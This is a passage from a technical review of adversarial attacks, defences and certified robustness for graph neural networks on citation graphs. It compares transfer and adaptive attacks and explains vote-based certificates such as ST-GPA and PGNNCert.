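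On Cora with 25% of edges changed, a network that ignores the links reached 62.1% accuracy, better than Jaccard-GCN (60.8%) and SVD-GCN (52.1%). Pro-GNN reached 69.7%, so it recovered useful information from the damaged graph. On PubMed, its lead over the network without links was under three points. Jin and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN against Nettack with one to five changes per target node, and on CiteSeer it beat an undefended GCN by 23 points at five changes. However, they attacked only nodes with more than ten links, which are the hardest to get misclassified, so the test shows little about a typical paper in these citation graphs.

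### Making the average harder to distort

RGCN, which Ngo and colleagues list as RobustGCN, represents each node by Gaussian distributions, with a mean and a variance for each feature, instead of a single list of numbers. In *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) expect abnormal links, such as those between different communities, to show up mainly in the variances. Each layer gives less weight to features with a high variance, and during training the model computes its loss on random samples from the distributions. In Zhang and Zitnik's comparison on Cora, RGCN classified 21.5% of targets correctly, worse than the undefended GCN. Zhang and Zitnik suggest that the variances can't absorb the change when all the fake links surround one node.

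Another approach is to replace the mean. Suppose a paper's three neighbours have the values 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for some feature, and an attacker adds a neighbour with −2.0. The mean falls from 0.9 to 0.175, but the median falls only to 0.85. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) starts from the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal X}\sum_{j}\|x_j-y\|.$$

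The medoid jumps from one neighbour to another as values change, which gives the training algorithm no useful gradient, so the Soft Medoid smooths these jumps.

Soft-Median-GDC (graph diffusion convolution), by Geisler and colleagues, does the same for the median. It also replaces each node's direct neighbours with up to 64 nodes that a random walk from the node visits most often. This gives the median many more values to work with when a paper has few links, which makes it harder for fake values to form a majority and cause the median to fail. In the example above, four fake neighbours move the median to −2.0, and the attacker's budget for a target with three links is five changes.

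GRAND changes the training data at random. It sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero, spreads the remaining features along the links for one step, two steps and so on, and adds up the results. It repeats this to produce several versions of the data. One ordinary neural network classifies all the versions, and the loss penalises disagreement between its predictions. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, GRAND is one of the defences that add a loss term to promote robustness, and an attacker can add the same term to the attack's objective. Training on random versions may make the network less dependent on any single neighbour, but it doesn't expose the network to deliberate attacks.

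### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does show the model deliberate attacks. It chooses the parameters that give the lowest loss under the worst permitted graph:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

$\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs that an attacker could make from $G$ within the budget. In each round of training, an attack alters the graph to fool the current model, and the model then trains on the altered graph. This works well for image classifiers, but the early results on graphs were misleading.

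In the transductive setting, a model can appear robust just by memorising the clean graph. Earlier methods, including the best-known one, published by Xu and colleagues in 2019, also used self-training. They first trained an ordinary GCN on the clean graph and used it to guess the labels of all unlabelled papers, including the test papers. They then trained a second model on attacked graphs, using those guesses as labels.

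This leaks information about the clean graph to the second model. When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, most of the gain came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the GCN less robust. GPRGNN, a more flexible network, came close to perfect robustness by learning which label went with each paper's words and making little use of links.

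Gosch and colleagues made three changes. They moved to the inductive setting, removing the validation and test papers from the training graph. They used models that learn how far to spread information along the links. GPRGNN, for example, computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\hat A^kH\Big),$$

where $H$ comes from the node's own features and the learned number $\gamma_k$ sets the influence of information from $k$ steps away. A GCN has a fixed scheme that it can't adjust in this way.

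Finally, they limited how many links the training attack could change at each node, as well as in the whole graph. Earlier attacks on many nodes at once limited only the total for the whole graph, and most of the nodes they fooled had received more changes than they had links. Models trained against such attacks learn to ignore the graph almost entirely. The new attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD. It goes through the possible changes in order of estimated value and accepts each one only if the total budget and the budgets of both endpoints allow it. On all graphs except OGB-arXiv, a node's budget was half its degree, rounded down.

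The table shows accuracy on new papers when the number of links LR-BCD could change was capped at 25% of the number the targets had. The attacker knew the model, including its defence.

| Model | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, attacked | CiteSeer, clean | CiteSeer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5% | 48.5% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 83.5% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 83.3% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 70.1% |

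Soft-Median-GDC reached 61.5% on CiteSeer under the same attack. Adversarial training helped a GCN less, raising its accuracy under attack from 45.3% to 56.2%. Much of the gain therefore depends on a model that can adjust how it uses the links.

The limit per node makes these attacks much milder than Nettack's. It allows no changes to a paper with one link and one change to a paper with two or three links, while Nettack's usual rule allows three to five. Gosch and colleagues also tested only evasion attacks. If someone has already poisoned the graph, adversarial training starts from the poisoned version and treats its fake links as real.

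### What the defences assume and what they cost

| Defence | Assumption | Clean accuracy compared with a GCN | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Linked nodes share features | 0.2 points lower on Cora-ML, 0.1 higher on CiteSeer | One pass over the links, 4–8 seconds in total |
| SVD-GCN | A few strong patterns describe the graph | 3–6 points lower on the targets | A matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes |
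| Pro-GNN | The same, plus few links and similar neighbours | At most 0.5 points lower on citation networks, 2.5 lower on PolBlogs | A singular value decomposition at every update of the graph |
| GNNGuard | Linked nodes have similar features | About the same | Proportional to the number of links |
| GPRGNN with adversarial training | Later attacks resemble those in training | 0.8 points higher on Cora-ML, 4.2 lower on Squirrel | An attack of 20 steps in most training rounds |

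The figures for Jaccard-GCN leave out training runs with unusually low accuracy, which Wu and colleagues discarded as outliers. SVD-GCN uses a lot of memory because its approximation of the adjacency matrix has non-zero entries almost everywhere, while the original is mostly zeros. *GARNET* (2022) identifies this density as the main obstacle to using low-rank defences on large graphs. For the 169,343 papers in OGB-arXiv, the full approximation would take around 115 GB at four bytes per entry.

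The most important assumption behind these defences is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard all treat a link between dissimilar nodes as suspicious, which makes no sense on graphs where most genuine links join dissimilar nodes. For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik offer a variant of GNNGuard that compares how often each node occupies each of the 73 orbits counted by the GOttack attack, rather than comparing node features. On artificial graphs where a node's class was its structural role, the variant raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%. Those graphs suit this measure perfectly, so the result may not carry over to Wikipedia graphs such as Chameleon, where the standard GNNGuard deleted every link.

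The features also have to be informative. The blogs in PolBlogs have none, so researchers give each blog a feature of its own. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of zero, and Jaccard-GCN would delete every edge. Even good features show only whether two nodes look alike, so a similarity filter would catch few of the edges an attacker adds between a paper and similar-looking papers from another class. Richer features, such as the language-model features that Ma and colleagues tested, might reduce this problem.

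### Do any of them check the degree distribution?

None of these defences compares the graph's degree distribution with an expected one. Jaccard-GCN uses only words. SVD-GCN fits a power law to the degrees, but only to choose the rank. Pro-GNN uses degrees to scale the features in its smoothness term, and its sparsity term limits the sum of all degrees but not how the links are distributed. GNNGuard counts a node's neighbours to set its weights, and its variant for dissimilar neighbours includes degree among its 73 counts. RGCN relies on variances, Soft-Median-GDC on the values of nearby nodes, and GRAND on agreement between random copies. The adversarial training by Gosch and colleagues uses degrees to set each node's budget.

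Adding such a check would be of little use against Nettack, whose changes have already passed one.

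## Do the defences hold when the attack is designed against them?

The defences mostly do not hold against attacks designed for them. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed separate attacks for seven popular defences, the robustness they measured fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. A few later designs hold up better, but under heavy attack even the best of them only matches a network that ignores the links.

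### Testing a defence with a borrowed attack

Until about 2022, most researchers tested a new defence by running Nettack or Metattack against a plain GCN, then training the defended model on the altered graph. This is a transfer attack, because the attacker chooses changes that fool one model and relies on them to fool another. The practice was so common that many papers didn't mention it. Others named PGD, the gradient attack that adjusts edge-flip probabilities, without saying they had run it against a plain GCN.

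Let $\ell_{\text{GCN}}(A')$ be the target's loss when a plain GCN works with the altered graph $A'$, and $\ell_{\text{def}}(A')$ its loss under the defended model. A transfer attack finds

$$A_T=\arg\max_{A'}\ \ell_{\text{GCN}}(A'),$$

and the test reports $\ell_{\text{def}}(A_T)$. An attacker who knows the defence can search for the graph that maximises $\ell_{\text{def}}$ itself, and

$$\ell_{\text{def}}(A_T)\le\max_{A'}\ \ell_{\text{def}}(A').$$

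Testing a defence with a transfer attack can overestimate its robustness but never underestimate it, and the result does not show how large any overestimate is.

Jaccard-GCN deletes links between papers with no words in common, which include many of the links Nettack adds. A transfer test shows that the filter removes them, but we learn very little from it about links to papers from the wrong class that share two or three words with the target. These may be only slightly less damaging, but an attacker working against a plain GCN has no reason to prefer them.

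*GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, argues that most defences later failed because they relied on chosen traits of the fake edges, and an attacker can restrict the search to edges without those traits.

Defences for image classifiers had already failed against attacks designed to beat them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences. Those seven had hidden the gradients that attackers follow without removing the underlying weakness.

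### Putting the defence into the attacker's objective

An adaptive attack has the same budget but maximises $\ell_{\text{def}}$ instead of $\ell_{\text{GCN}}$. In a poisoning attack, the inner training problem also changes, because the attacker has to anticipate what the defended model will learn from the altered graph.

The simplest attack designed against a defence doesn't need gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote a greedy search that tries every edge flip touching the target or one of its neighbours, runs the trained, defended model on each resulting graph, and keeps the flip that most worsens the prediction for the target. This is Nettack's loop with the real model in place of the surrogate. For a paper with five links in a graph of 2,485 papers, each change takes almost 15,000 runs of the model. The search was usually the strongest single-node attack in their study.

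Gradient attacks are faster but need more care. If a defence deletes an edge, the gradient for that edge is zero, and a gradient attack will never select it. Attackers usually get around this by searching with a smooth approximation of the defence, then testing the chosen changes on the unmodified defence. A failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have stalled before finding a successful attack.

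Nettack rarely became stronger when it used the defended model's weights in place of its surrogate's, but became much stronger when the researchers also made it account for the edges that a defence would discard.

### How the study tested seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they change the graph, the training or the network. They picked seven that covered the range, preferring highly cited ones with public code: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't favour defences that turned out to be easy to break. They left out adversarial training, partly because it might reinforce an attack on a graph that is already poisoned.

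The researchers used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, in versions with 2,485 and 2,110 papers, and repeated everything on five random splits. In each split they drew 120 targets: 20 each with one, two, three and five links, 20 with eight to ten, and 20 with 15 to 25. The budget was a percentage of the target's degree, up to 200%. At that maximum, the attacker can make ten changes against a paper with five links, three more than under Nettack's usual rule, and two against a paper with one link, one fewer than under that rule. For attacks on overall accuracy, the budget went up to 15% of all links. The researchers did not include a degree test because they regard it as a weak extra defence.

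Many of the defences did badly with the settings their designers recommended. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that kept clean accuracy and improved robustness to adaptive attacks, both for the defences and for the plain GCN. Most of the defences improved substantially, and so did the GCN. GNNGuard was an exception and kept its original settings. This procedure is generous to the defences, since someone deploying one would not normally know which attack to tune it against.

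### The robustness curve

For each defence and budget, the researchers ran several attacks, tried the altered graphs they had made for the other defences, and kept the lowest resulting accuracy. Joining these lowest points gives a robustness curve, which never rises as the budget grows because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller attack.

The area under the curve summarises it as a single number. With the budget axis rescaled to length 1, the area is the average share of targets, across budgets, that the model still classifies correctly. If a model gets 90% of targets right without an attack, 50% at a budget of 100% of their degree and 10% at 200%, with straight lines in between, the area is 0.5. This allows defences to be compared without picking one budget, and losing clean accuracy lowers a defence's score.

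Attacks on overall accuracy need a stopping point, because accuracy keeps falling at budgets that no attacker would realistically have. The researchers count only the area above the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that ignores the links:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the network without links, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$, the user would do better to ignore the graph. The result is rescaled so that the network without links scores 0 and a model with perfect accuracy scores 1.

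### What remained of the protection

Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on the same defences, using Nettack for single nodes. Switching to adaptive attacks lowered the areas by an average of 40% in relative terms on Cora-ML, and by a similar amount on CiteSeer. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

Under the strongest attacks on overall accuracy, almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others did about as well. When attacks targeted single nodes, most defences offered little or no gain over the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept part of their advantage in some settings, though GRAND did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML. Researchers developed most of these defences on the same two datasets, so results on other graphs could be worse.

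SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after the attacker changed 2% of the edges, far worse than a model that ignores the links. The defence's designers had argued that attacks which pass Nettack's degree test can't get through their low-rank approximation. Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't apply that test, so they haven't strictly refuted the argument, but the defence would probably have failed even with the test. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN linked very well-connected nodes, and one more link barely changes the log-degree of such a node. In the earlier estimate for a graph with 2,200 counted nodes, the attacker could shift the sum of log-degrees by about 3.6. Linking a target with five links to seven papers with 50 links each shifts it by only about 1.0.

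Because the attack budget grew in proportion to a node's degree, well-connected nodes were no harder to attack. One change to a paper with one link succeeded about as often as five changes to a paper with five links.

In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than attacks designed for the other models did. Some of those other attacks came close, especially the ones made for Pro-GNN, so the researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. The test can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs made specifically for it.

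In a single run on the much larger OGB-arXiv, a variant of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features offered some protection against a transfer attack but performed slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive one.

### What the study leaves uncertain

For single-node poisoning, the setting closest to Nettack, Mujkanovic and colleagues optimised each attack against an already trained model, as for evasion, and then retrained the model on the altered graph. An attacker who accounted for the retraining could do more damage, so the true robustness may be even lower than they measured. For attacks on overall accuracy, the researchers did optimise through the training process.

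Reusing an evasion graph can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Some of the graphs made to attack Pro-GNN worked only if the model was retrained from the same random starting weights. The researchers reduced this problem, but it shows how easily a weak attack can make a defence look strong.

Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because someone may find a stronger one. Researchers have spent years learning to attack the GCN, so its limit is probably closer to its true robustness than the limits for the seven defences are to theirs. The defences may therefore compare even less favourably with the GCN than the study suggests.

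### Newer defences under direct attack

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on several newer defences and on their own, RUNG, in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. The table gives the percentage of Cora-ML targets that each model classified correctly when PGD attacked the trained model directly. The attack budget is a percentage of the target's degree.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
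|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 82.5 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| GARNET | 82.4 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
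| Network without links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

Many of the standard deviations are around ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Jaccard-GCN, Pro-GNN and GRAND perform close to the undefended GCN, as in the earlier study. GARNET and the soft median protect well against small attack budgets but fail against larger ones.

Hou and colleagues explain why a median eventually fails. Let $y$ be the distance between the representations of two linked nodes, scaled by their degrees. Median-like methods give the link a weight proportional to $1/y$, so the neighbour pulls on the target with a force of $y\times\frac1y=1$, however far away it is. One fake neighbour can't pull very hard, but ten pull ten times as hard as one. RUNG uses the weight

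$$\max\left(0,\ \frac1y-\frac1\gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a cut-off that the user sets. The pull is then $1-y/\gamma$, which shrinks with distance and disappears at $\gamma$. Distant fake neighbours therefore have no influence, no matter how many the attacker adds, and attacks on RUNG end up using links between nodes with similar representations.

RUNG's lead is large, but at attack budgets of 50% and above it is no more accurate than the network that ignores links, because it gains nothing from the graph and relies on each paper's own words. RUNG is still useful, because it is about 11 points more accurate than that network when there is no attack. The comparison may favour RUNG, since its designers ran the test and chose its settings for robustness.

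### Why GNNGuard looks strong in the 2026 benchmark

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was clearly the best defence on citation networks, with only about 5% of targets misclassified after one change. In the table above, it is only somewhat better than a GCN. Both results can be right because the attackers know different things. Ngo and colleagues assume that neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they exclude attacks designed to get around a particular defence. Their attackers therefore tend to add edges that GNNGuard discards, but an attacker who knows about GNNGuard can choose others.

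The budgets and targets differ too, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The adaptive tests that broke GNNGuard also followed its published code, which drops links below a fixed similarity but switches off the learned pruning described in the original paper. The full method might do better, though nothing in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues suggests that it would withstand the attacks.

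The benchmark includes one adaptive comparison, which leaves out GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD against ElasticGNN and RobustGCN in two ways, with a fixed GCN surrogate and directly against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. On Cora, with one change per target made before RobustGCN's prediction, the direct version fooled 27.7% of targets and the surrogate version 32.4%. An attacker who knows the defence could always use the surrogate's changes, so the best direct attack should be at least as strong. The direct search must therefore have missed better changes, and the comparison offers little reassurance about the defences.

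### Which attacker should a test assume?

Mujkanovic and colleagues want adaptive attacks to be the standard test, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence. If a model survives an attacker who knows everything, a real attacker is less likely to find a remaining weakness. Designers also publish their defences, often with code, so a defence that relies on secrecy may not work for long. The testing is also feasible, since a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

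Ngo and colleagues study the practical case, where an attacker may not know which model a company uses. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks matter for security, since real attackers are unlikely to know everything about the model and data. Fixed attacks also make it easier to compare many defences fairly. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so a defence that nobody has tried hard to break can look better than one that many people have tried to break.

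Much of the disagreement is about how likely the attacker is to know or guess the defence. The method is much easier to know than the weights, and a poisoner can't know the final weights because the model hasn't been trained yet. The poisoner can still train a private copy of the defended model and attack that. Hou and colleagues tested this approach on RUNG, using evasion rather than poisoning, and found that attacks designed on a separate copy were only slightly weaker than attacks designed on the model itself. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems to offer little protection.

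Keeping the choice of defence secret may help more, as GNNGuard's results suggest, but an attacker can prepare for several defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that poisoned graphs made for RGCN and Pro-GNN were together nearly as damaging to the other models as those made for any other pair. The benchmark's figures are a reasonable guide to the risk from an attacker who hasn't considered defences, but they aren't grounds for claiming that a defence is robust.

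### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers do test their defences against stronger attackers. *Less is More* (2025) introduces GCN-MLP, a model trained by contrastive learning (comparing different views of the same data, without labels), and attacks it with versions of PGD and PR-BCD that use knowledge of the model to change both edges and features. It reports better robustness than eight competing methods, although GCN-MLP is less accurate than its competitors on Cora without an attack. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests adaptive and non-adaptive attacks separately, using three attacks for the non-adaptive tests and a gradient attack for the adaptive ones.

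*RGDM* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate extra graph structures, which help to train another defence, SG-GSR. In the adaptive test, an attacker who knows about this process uses Metattack to change 25% of the edges in the final, augmented graph. RGDM still made SG-GSR more robust. The paper presents this as evidence for the tested attacks at one budget, not as a guarantee against every attacker with full knowledge. The attacker in this test changes the graph after RGDM has finished with it. A poisoner who can reach only the original data would have to find changes that survive the generation step, which could be easier or harder than attacking the augmented graph directly.

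Some defences have also moved away from filters based on one hand-picked trait. *GPromptShield* describes a defence that trains a detector on edges made by attacks and removes any edges that look foreign to the original graph. The detector still learns from particular attacks, so an attacker can try to produce edges unlike those in its training data.

These tests are better than ones using attacks that were not designed against the defence, and the reported gains are larger than the 2022 results would suggest. But the defences' designers ran the tests themselves, and designers have underestimated attackers before. Geisler and colleagues attacked Soft-Median-GDC directly when they introduced it, yet Mujkanovic and colleagues later lowered its measured robustness.

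## What can be guaranteed against changed edges?

A defender can prove that a prediction will survive a given number of changed edges, even if the attacker makes the changes before training. The proof applies only to a specially built classifier, in which many models each train on a small share of the edges and then vote. The strongest method of this kind can cover budgets as large as Nettack's, but its models make very little use of the graph's genuine edges.

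### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a prediction's robustness. If Nettack flips the prediction for a paper with four changes, that prediction withstands at most three. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction. If a certificate covers two changes to the same prediction, it withstands at least two, and nobody knows whether some set of three would flip it. Failing to certify a prediction doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, and *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) calls the robustness of such a prediction "merely unknown".

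Most certificates for graph networks cover only evasion. They prove that $f_\theta(A')=f_\theta(A)$ for every permitted graph $A'$, with the parameters $\theta$ fixed. A poisoned model has parameters $\theta(A')$ that depend on the altered graph, so the proof has to show that

$$f_{\theta(A')}(A')=f_{\theta(A)}(A).$$

The difference between evasion and poisoning matters even for links far from the target. In a trained two-layer GCN, a new link ten steps from the target can't affect its prediction, so an evasion certificate can ignore that link. But if the model trains on the altered graph, the link can change what the model learns from a labelled paper near the link, and so change the weights used for every paper.

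### Counting votes

Levine and Feizi found a way around this problem for image classifiers, which was to limit how many models a poisoner can reach. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extended the argument to graphs. For changed edges it works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, assigns each link to one of $k$ parts. It uses only the words of the two papers that the link joins.
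2. One model trains on each part. It sees every paper, all the words and all the training labels, but only that part's links.
3. Each model votes on the target's class, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The winner's lead determines how many changed edges the prediction can withstand.

Adding or deleting a link changes one part only, because the other links keep their places whatever the attacker does. The remaining $k-1$ models train on exactly the same data as before. If training is deterministic, with fixed random seeds, they come out identical and vote the same way. So $r$ changed edges can alter at most $r$ votes. (Replacing one link with another counts as two changes.)

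Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 for "theory" over "neural networks". The worst change moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Nine such changes leave the vote at 51 to 49. Ten produce a tie, which goes to the class with the lower number, and eleven reverse the result whatever the tie rule. The certificate therefore covers ten changed edges if "theory" has the lower number and nine if it doesn't. In general, it covers

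$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\left(n_{c'}+[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and the bracket equals 1 if the rival class would win a tie. If the 40 losing votes were split 25 to 15 between two classes, the prediction would withstand 17 changes. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than $k/2$, so a large guarantee needs many voters.

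The guarantee is probably too cautious, because it assumes that every changed edge reverses a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies the same kind of vote under changed labels. It obtains much stronger certificates by using knowledge of the individual models when the training data is divided into few parts.

### Ten links per voter

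Cora-ML has 7,981 links. Dividing them among 800 parts leaves about ten links in each, so at least 99% of the 2,810 papers have no neighbours in any given part. A GCN can learn almost nothing from such a graph. With more than about 30 parts, the vote without further help was less accurate than a network that ignores links.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore have each model train on its own part, predict the class of every paper, and add links between the pairs it most confidently places in the same class. A second model then trains on the enlarged graph. The researchers call this method ST-GPA (Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation). It adds up to 20 times as many links as the original graph contains. The proof still holds because each model's additions depend only on its own part.

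A network that ignores links provides the minimum standard for a structural certificate. No changed edge can affect it, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at any budget. These are the accuracies of ordinary models without an attack:

| Graph | Network without links | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
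| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

(APPNP classifies each paper from its own words and then spreads the predictions along the links.)

The ST-GPA paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changed edges, and cuts each curve off where it falls to the accuracy of the network without links. With 800 parts, no certificate can cover more than 400 changes. In a comparison of three types of network, which seems to use Cora-ML, the vote was about 76% accurate with no changes, roughly three points below an ordinary GCN and nine below an ordinary APPNP. It was also only two points above the network without links, so certified accuracy can fall by only about two points before the certificate stops being useful. It can fall further on Cora and PubMed, where links help an ordinary GCN more.

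The proof is sound, but it is unclear how much the vote gains from the graph. Each voter has around ten real links and usually thousands of invented ones, which it derives mainly from words and labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues note that adding parts can raise the guarantee without theoretical limit, but with 80,000 parts, at least nine in ten voters would have no real links. The published baseline doesn't invent links. A network that invents them in the same way but never sees the real ones would be a useful baseline, because no changed edge could affect it either.

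Adding links between papers of the same predicted class also makes sense only under homophily, when linked nodes usually share a class. On simulated graphs of 774 nodes with 100 parts, the certificates began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. Cora, at 81%, is well above this, but graphs such as Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, would need another way of filling in the parts.

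Training time is a further limit. With as many invented links as original ones, training took 1.9 seconds per part on Cora-ML and 67.8 seconds on OGB-arXiv. Training 800 parts one after another would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on OGB-arXiv, and the method usually adds many more links than this.

The researchers also attacked the vote with changes optimised against a single GCN, and the vote's accuracy barely changed. Because this is a transfer attack, it gives little evidence of how much the vote could withstand beyond its certificate. Nobody has yet built an attack that optimises against the division into parts and the vote together. The certificate doesn't depend on such tests, since it holds against attackers who know the whole defence.

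The guarantee depends on the attacker leaving the words alone. Nettack can change words as well as edges, and every voter takes every word as input. A changed word would also alter the input to the hash function, which could move all of that paper's links to other parts. One changed word could therefore affect any number of votes.

### PGNNCert and changes to whole nodes

PGNNCert, introduced in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of attacks, but with a weaker result. It also divides the links by hash and takes a vote. One version puts each link into a single part, as ST-GPA does, but hashes the index numbers of the two linked papers instead of their words. The other treats each link as two arrows, one in each direction, and puts all the arrows leaving a paper into the same part. An attacker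 who adds a fake paper then changes at most one vote, however many links the paper has. But a single changed link between existing papers can alter two votes, because its two arrows may be in different parts.

With 60 parts, the second version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% on Cora-ML at a perturbation size of 25. If all the changes are to links, the paper's theorem implies that the guarantee covers only 12 changed links. The second version's accuracy without an attack was 68%, compared with 73% for a GCN.

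Gosch, Chen and colleagues reran PGNNCert on its original data splits and found it less accurate than the network without links on every dataset. Edge changes cannot affect a network that does not use links, so a user would do better to discard the graph when defending against them. The researchers also dispute that PGNNCert can certify changes to node features in node classification, because every voter still receives every node as input.

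### Certificates that follow the training

Two other certificates analyse how the training data affect the trained model. They rely on the mathematical result that an extremely wide network trained with a particular loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that is much easier to analyse. The support vector machine uses a kernel, a table of numbers $Q$ in which $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly training on node $j$ affects the prediction for node $i$.

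Nettack avoids the attacker's two-level problem by freezing its surrogate's weights. The certificate instead reduces the problem to one level by replacing the training step with the known conditions for an optimal support vector machine. A solver then searches for the poisoned data that push the target furthest towards another class. If even those data leave the prediction unchanged, the certificate holds.

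QPCert, from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024), covers changed features. LabelCert, from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024), covers changed labels. Neither covers changed edges. Changing a label leaves $Q$ unchanged, and small changes to features move its entries within calculable limits. For a GCN, the normalised graph matrix appears several times in the formula for $Q$, so changing one edge affects $Q$ in a much more complicated way. Gosch et al. call certification against structural changes an open problem.

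Both methods also apply strictly only to infinitely wide networks, though a version of each holds with high probability for networks that are wide enough. The GCNs in the ST-GPA experiments had only eight hidden units. LabelCert needs three on/off variables for each labelled node, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. It would need 843 variables for the 281 labelled papers that Zügner and colleagues used for training on Cora-ML.

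Within these limits, LabelCert's upper and lower bounds meet, so its result is exact. On a two-class part of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, where the attacker could change one label, APPNP had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for a neural network that ignores links. Using the links therefore helped against false labels, although a network that ignores them cannot be affected by false links.

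| Certificate | Poisoning it covers | Models | Largest graphs or label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | Edges, labels or both | Any, as a vote | PubMed for edges, OGB-arXiv for labels |
| PGNNCert | Edges and nodes, features disputed | Any, as a vote | PubMed |
| QPCert | Features | Very wide networks | Cora-ML with 20 labels per class |
| LabelCert | Labels | Very wide networks | Cora-ML and CiteSeer, up to about 200 labels |

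On small graphs, ST-GPA's joint certificate for edges and labels guarantees almost nothing against even one change, because there are only enough labels for around ten voters.

### Certified budgets and the attacker's budget

Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, or seven changes for a paper with five links. Certifying the prediction against seven changes requires the winning class to lead by 14 votes, or 15 if it would lose a tie, which is a small lead out of 800 votes. For a paper with 100 links, the budget is 102 and the required lead is 204 or 205. ST-GPA can certify predictions against both budgets, though the published results don't show what share of papers has the required lead. PGNNCert covers 12 link changes, enough for Nettack's budget on papers with up to ten links.

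Attacks on overall accuracy are harder to guarantee against. ST-GPA can certify a prediction against at most 400 changes, about 5% of Cora-ML's links (counting each link once), and only when the vote is unanimous. Certified accuracy also understates robustness to such attacks, because it assumes the worst graph for each node separately, while a real attacker must use one poisoned graph for all of them. LabelCert's collective certificate accounts for this. With 20% of the labels changed on the two-class graph, it covered more than 40% of predictions for each graph network shown, while the separate certificates covered none. The edge certificates in ST-GPA and PGNNCert treat each node separately.

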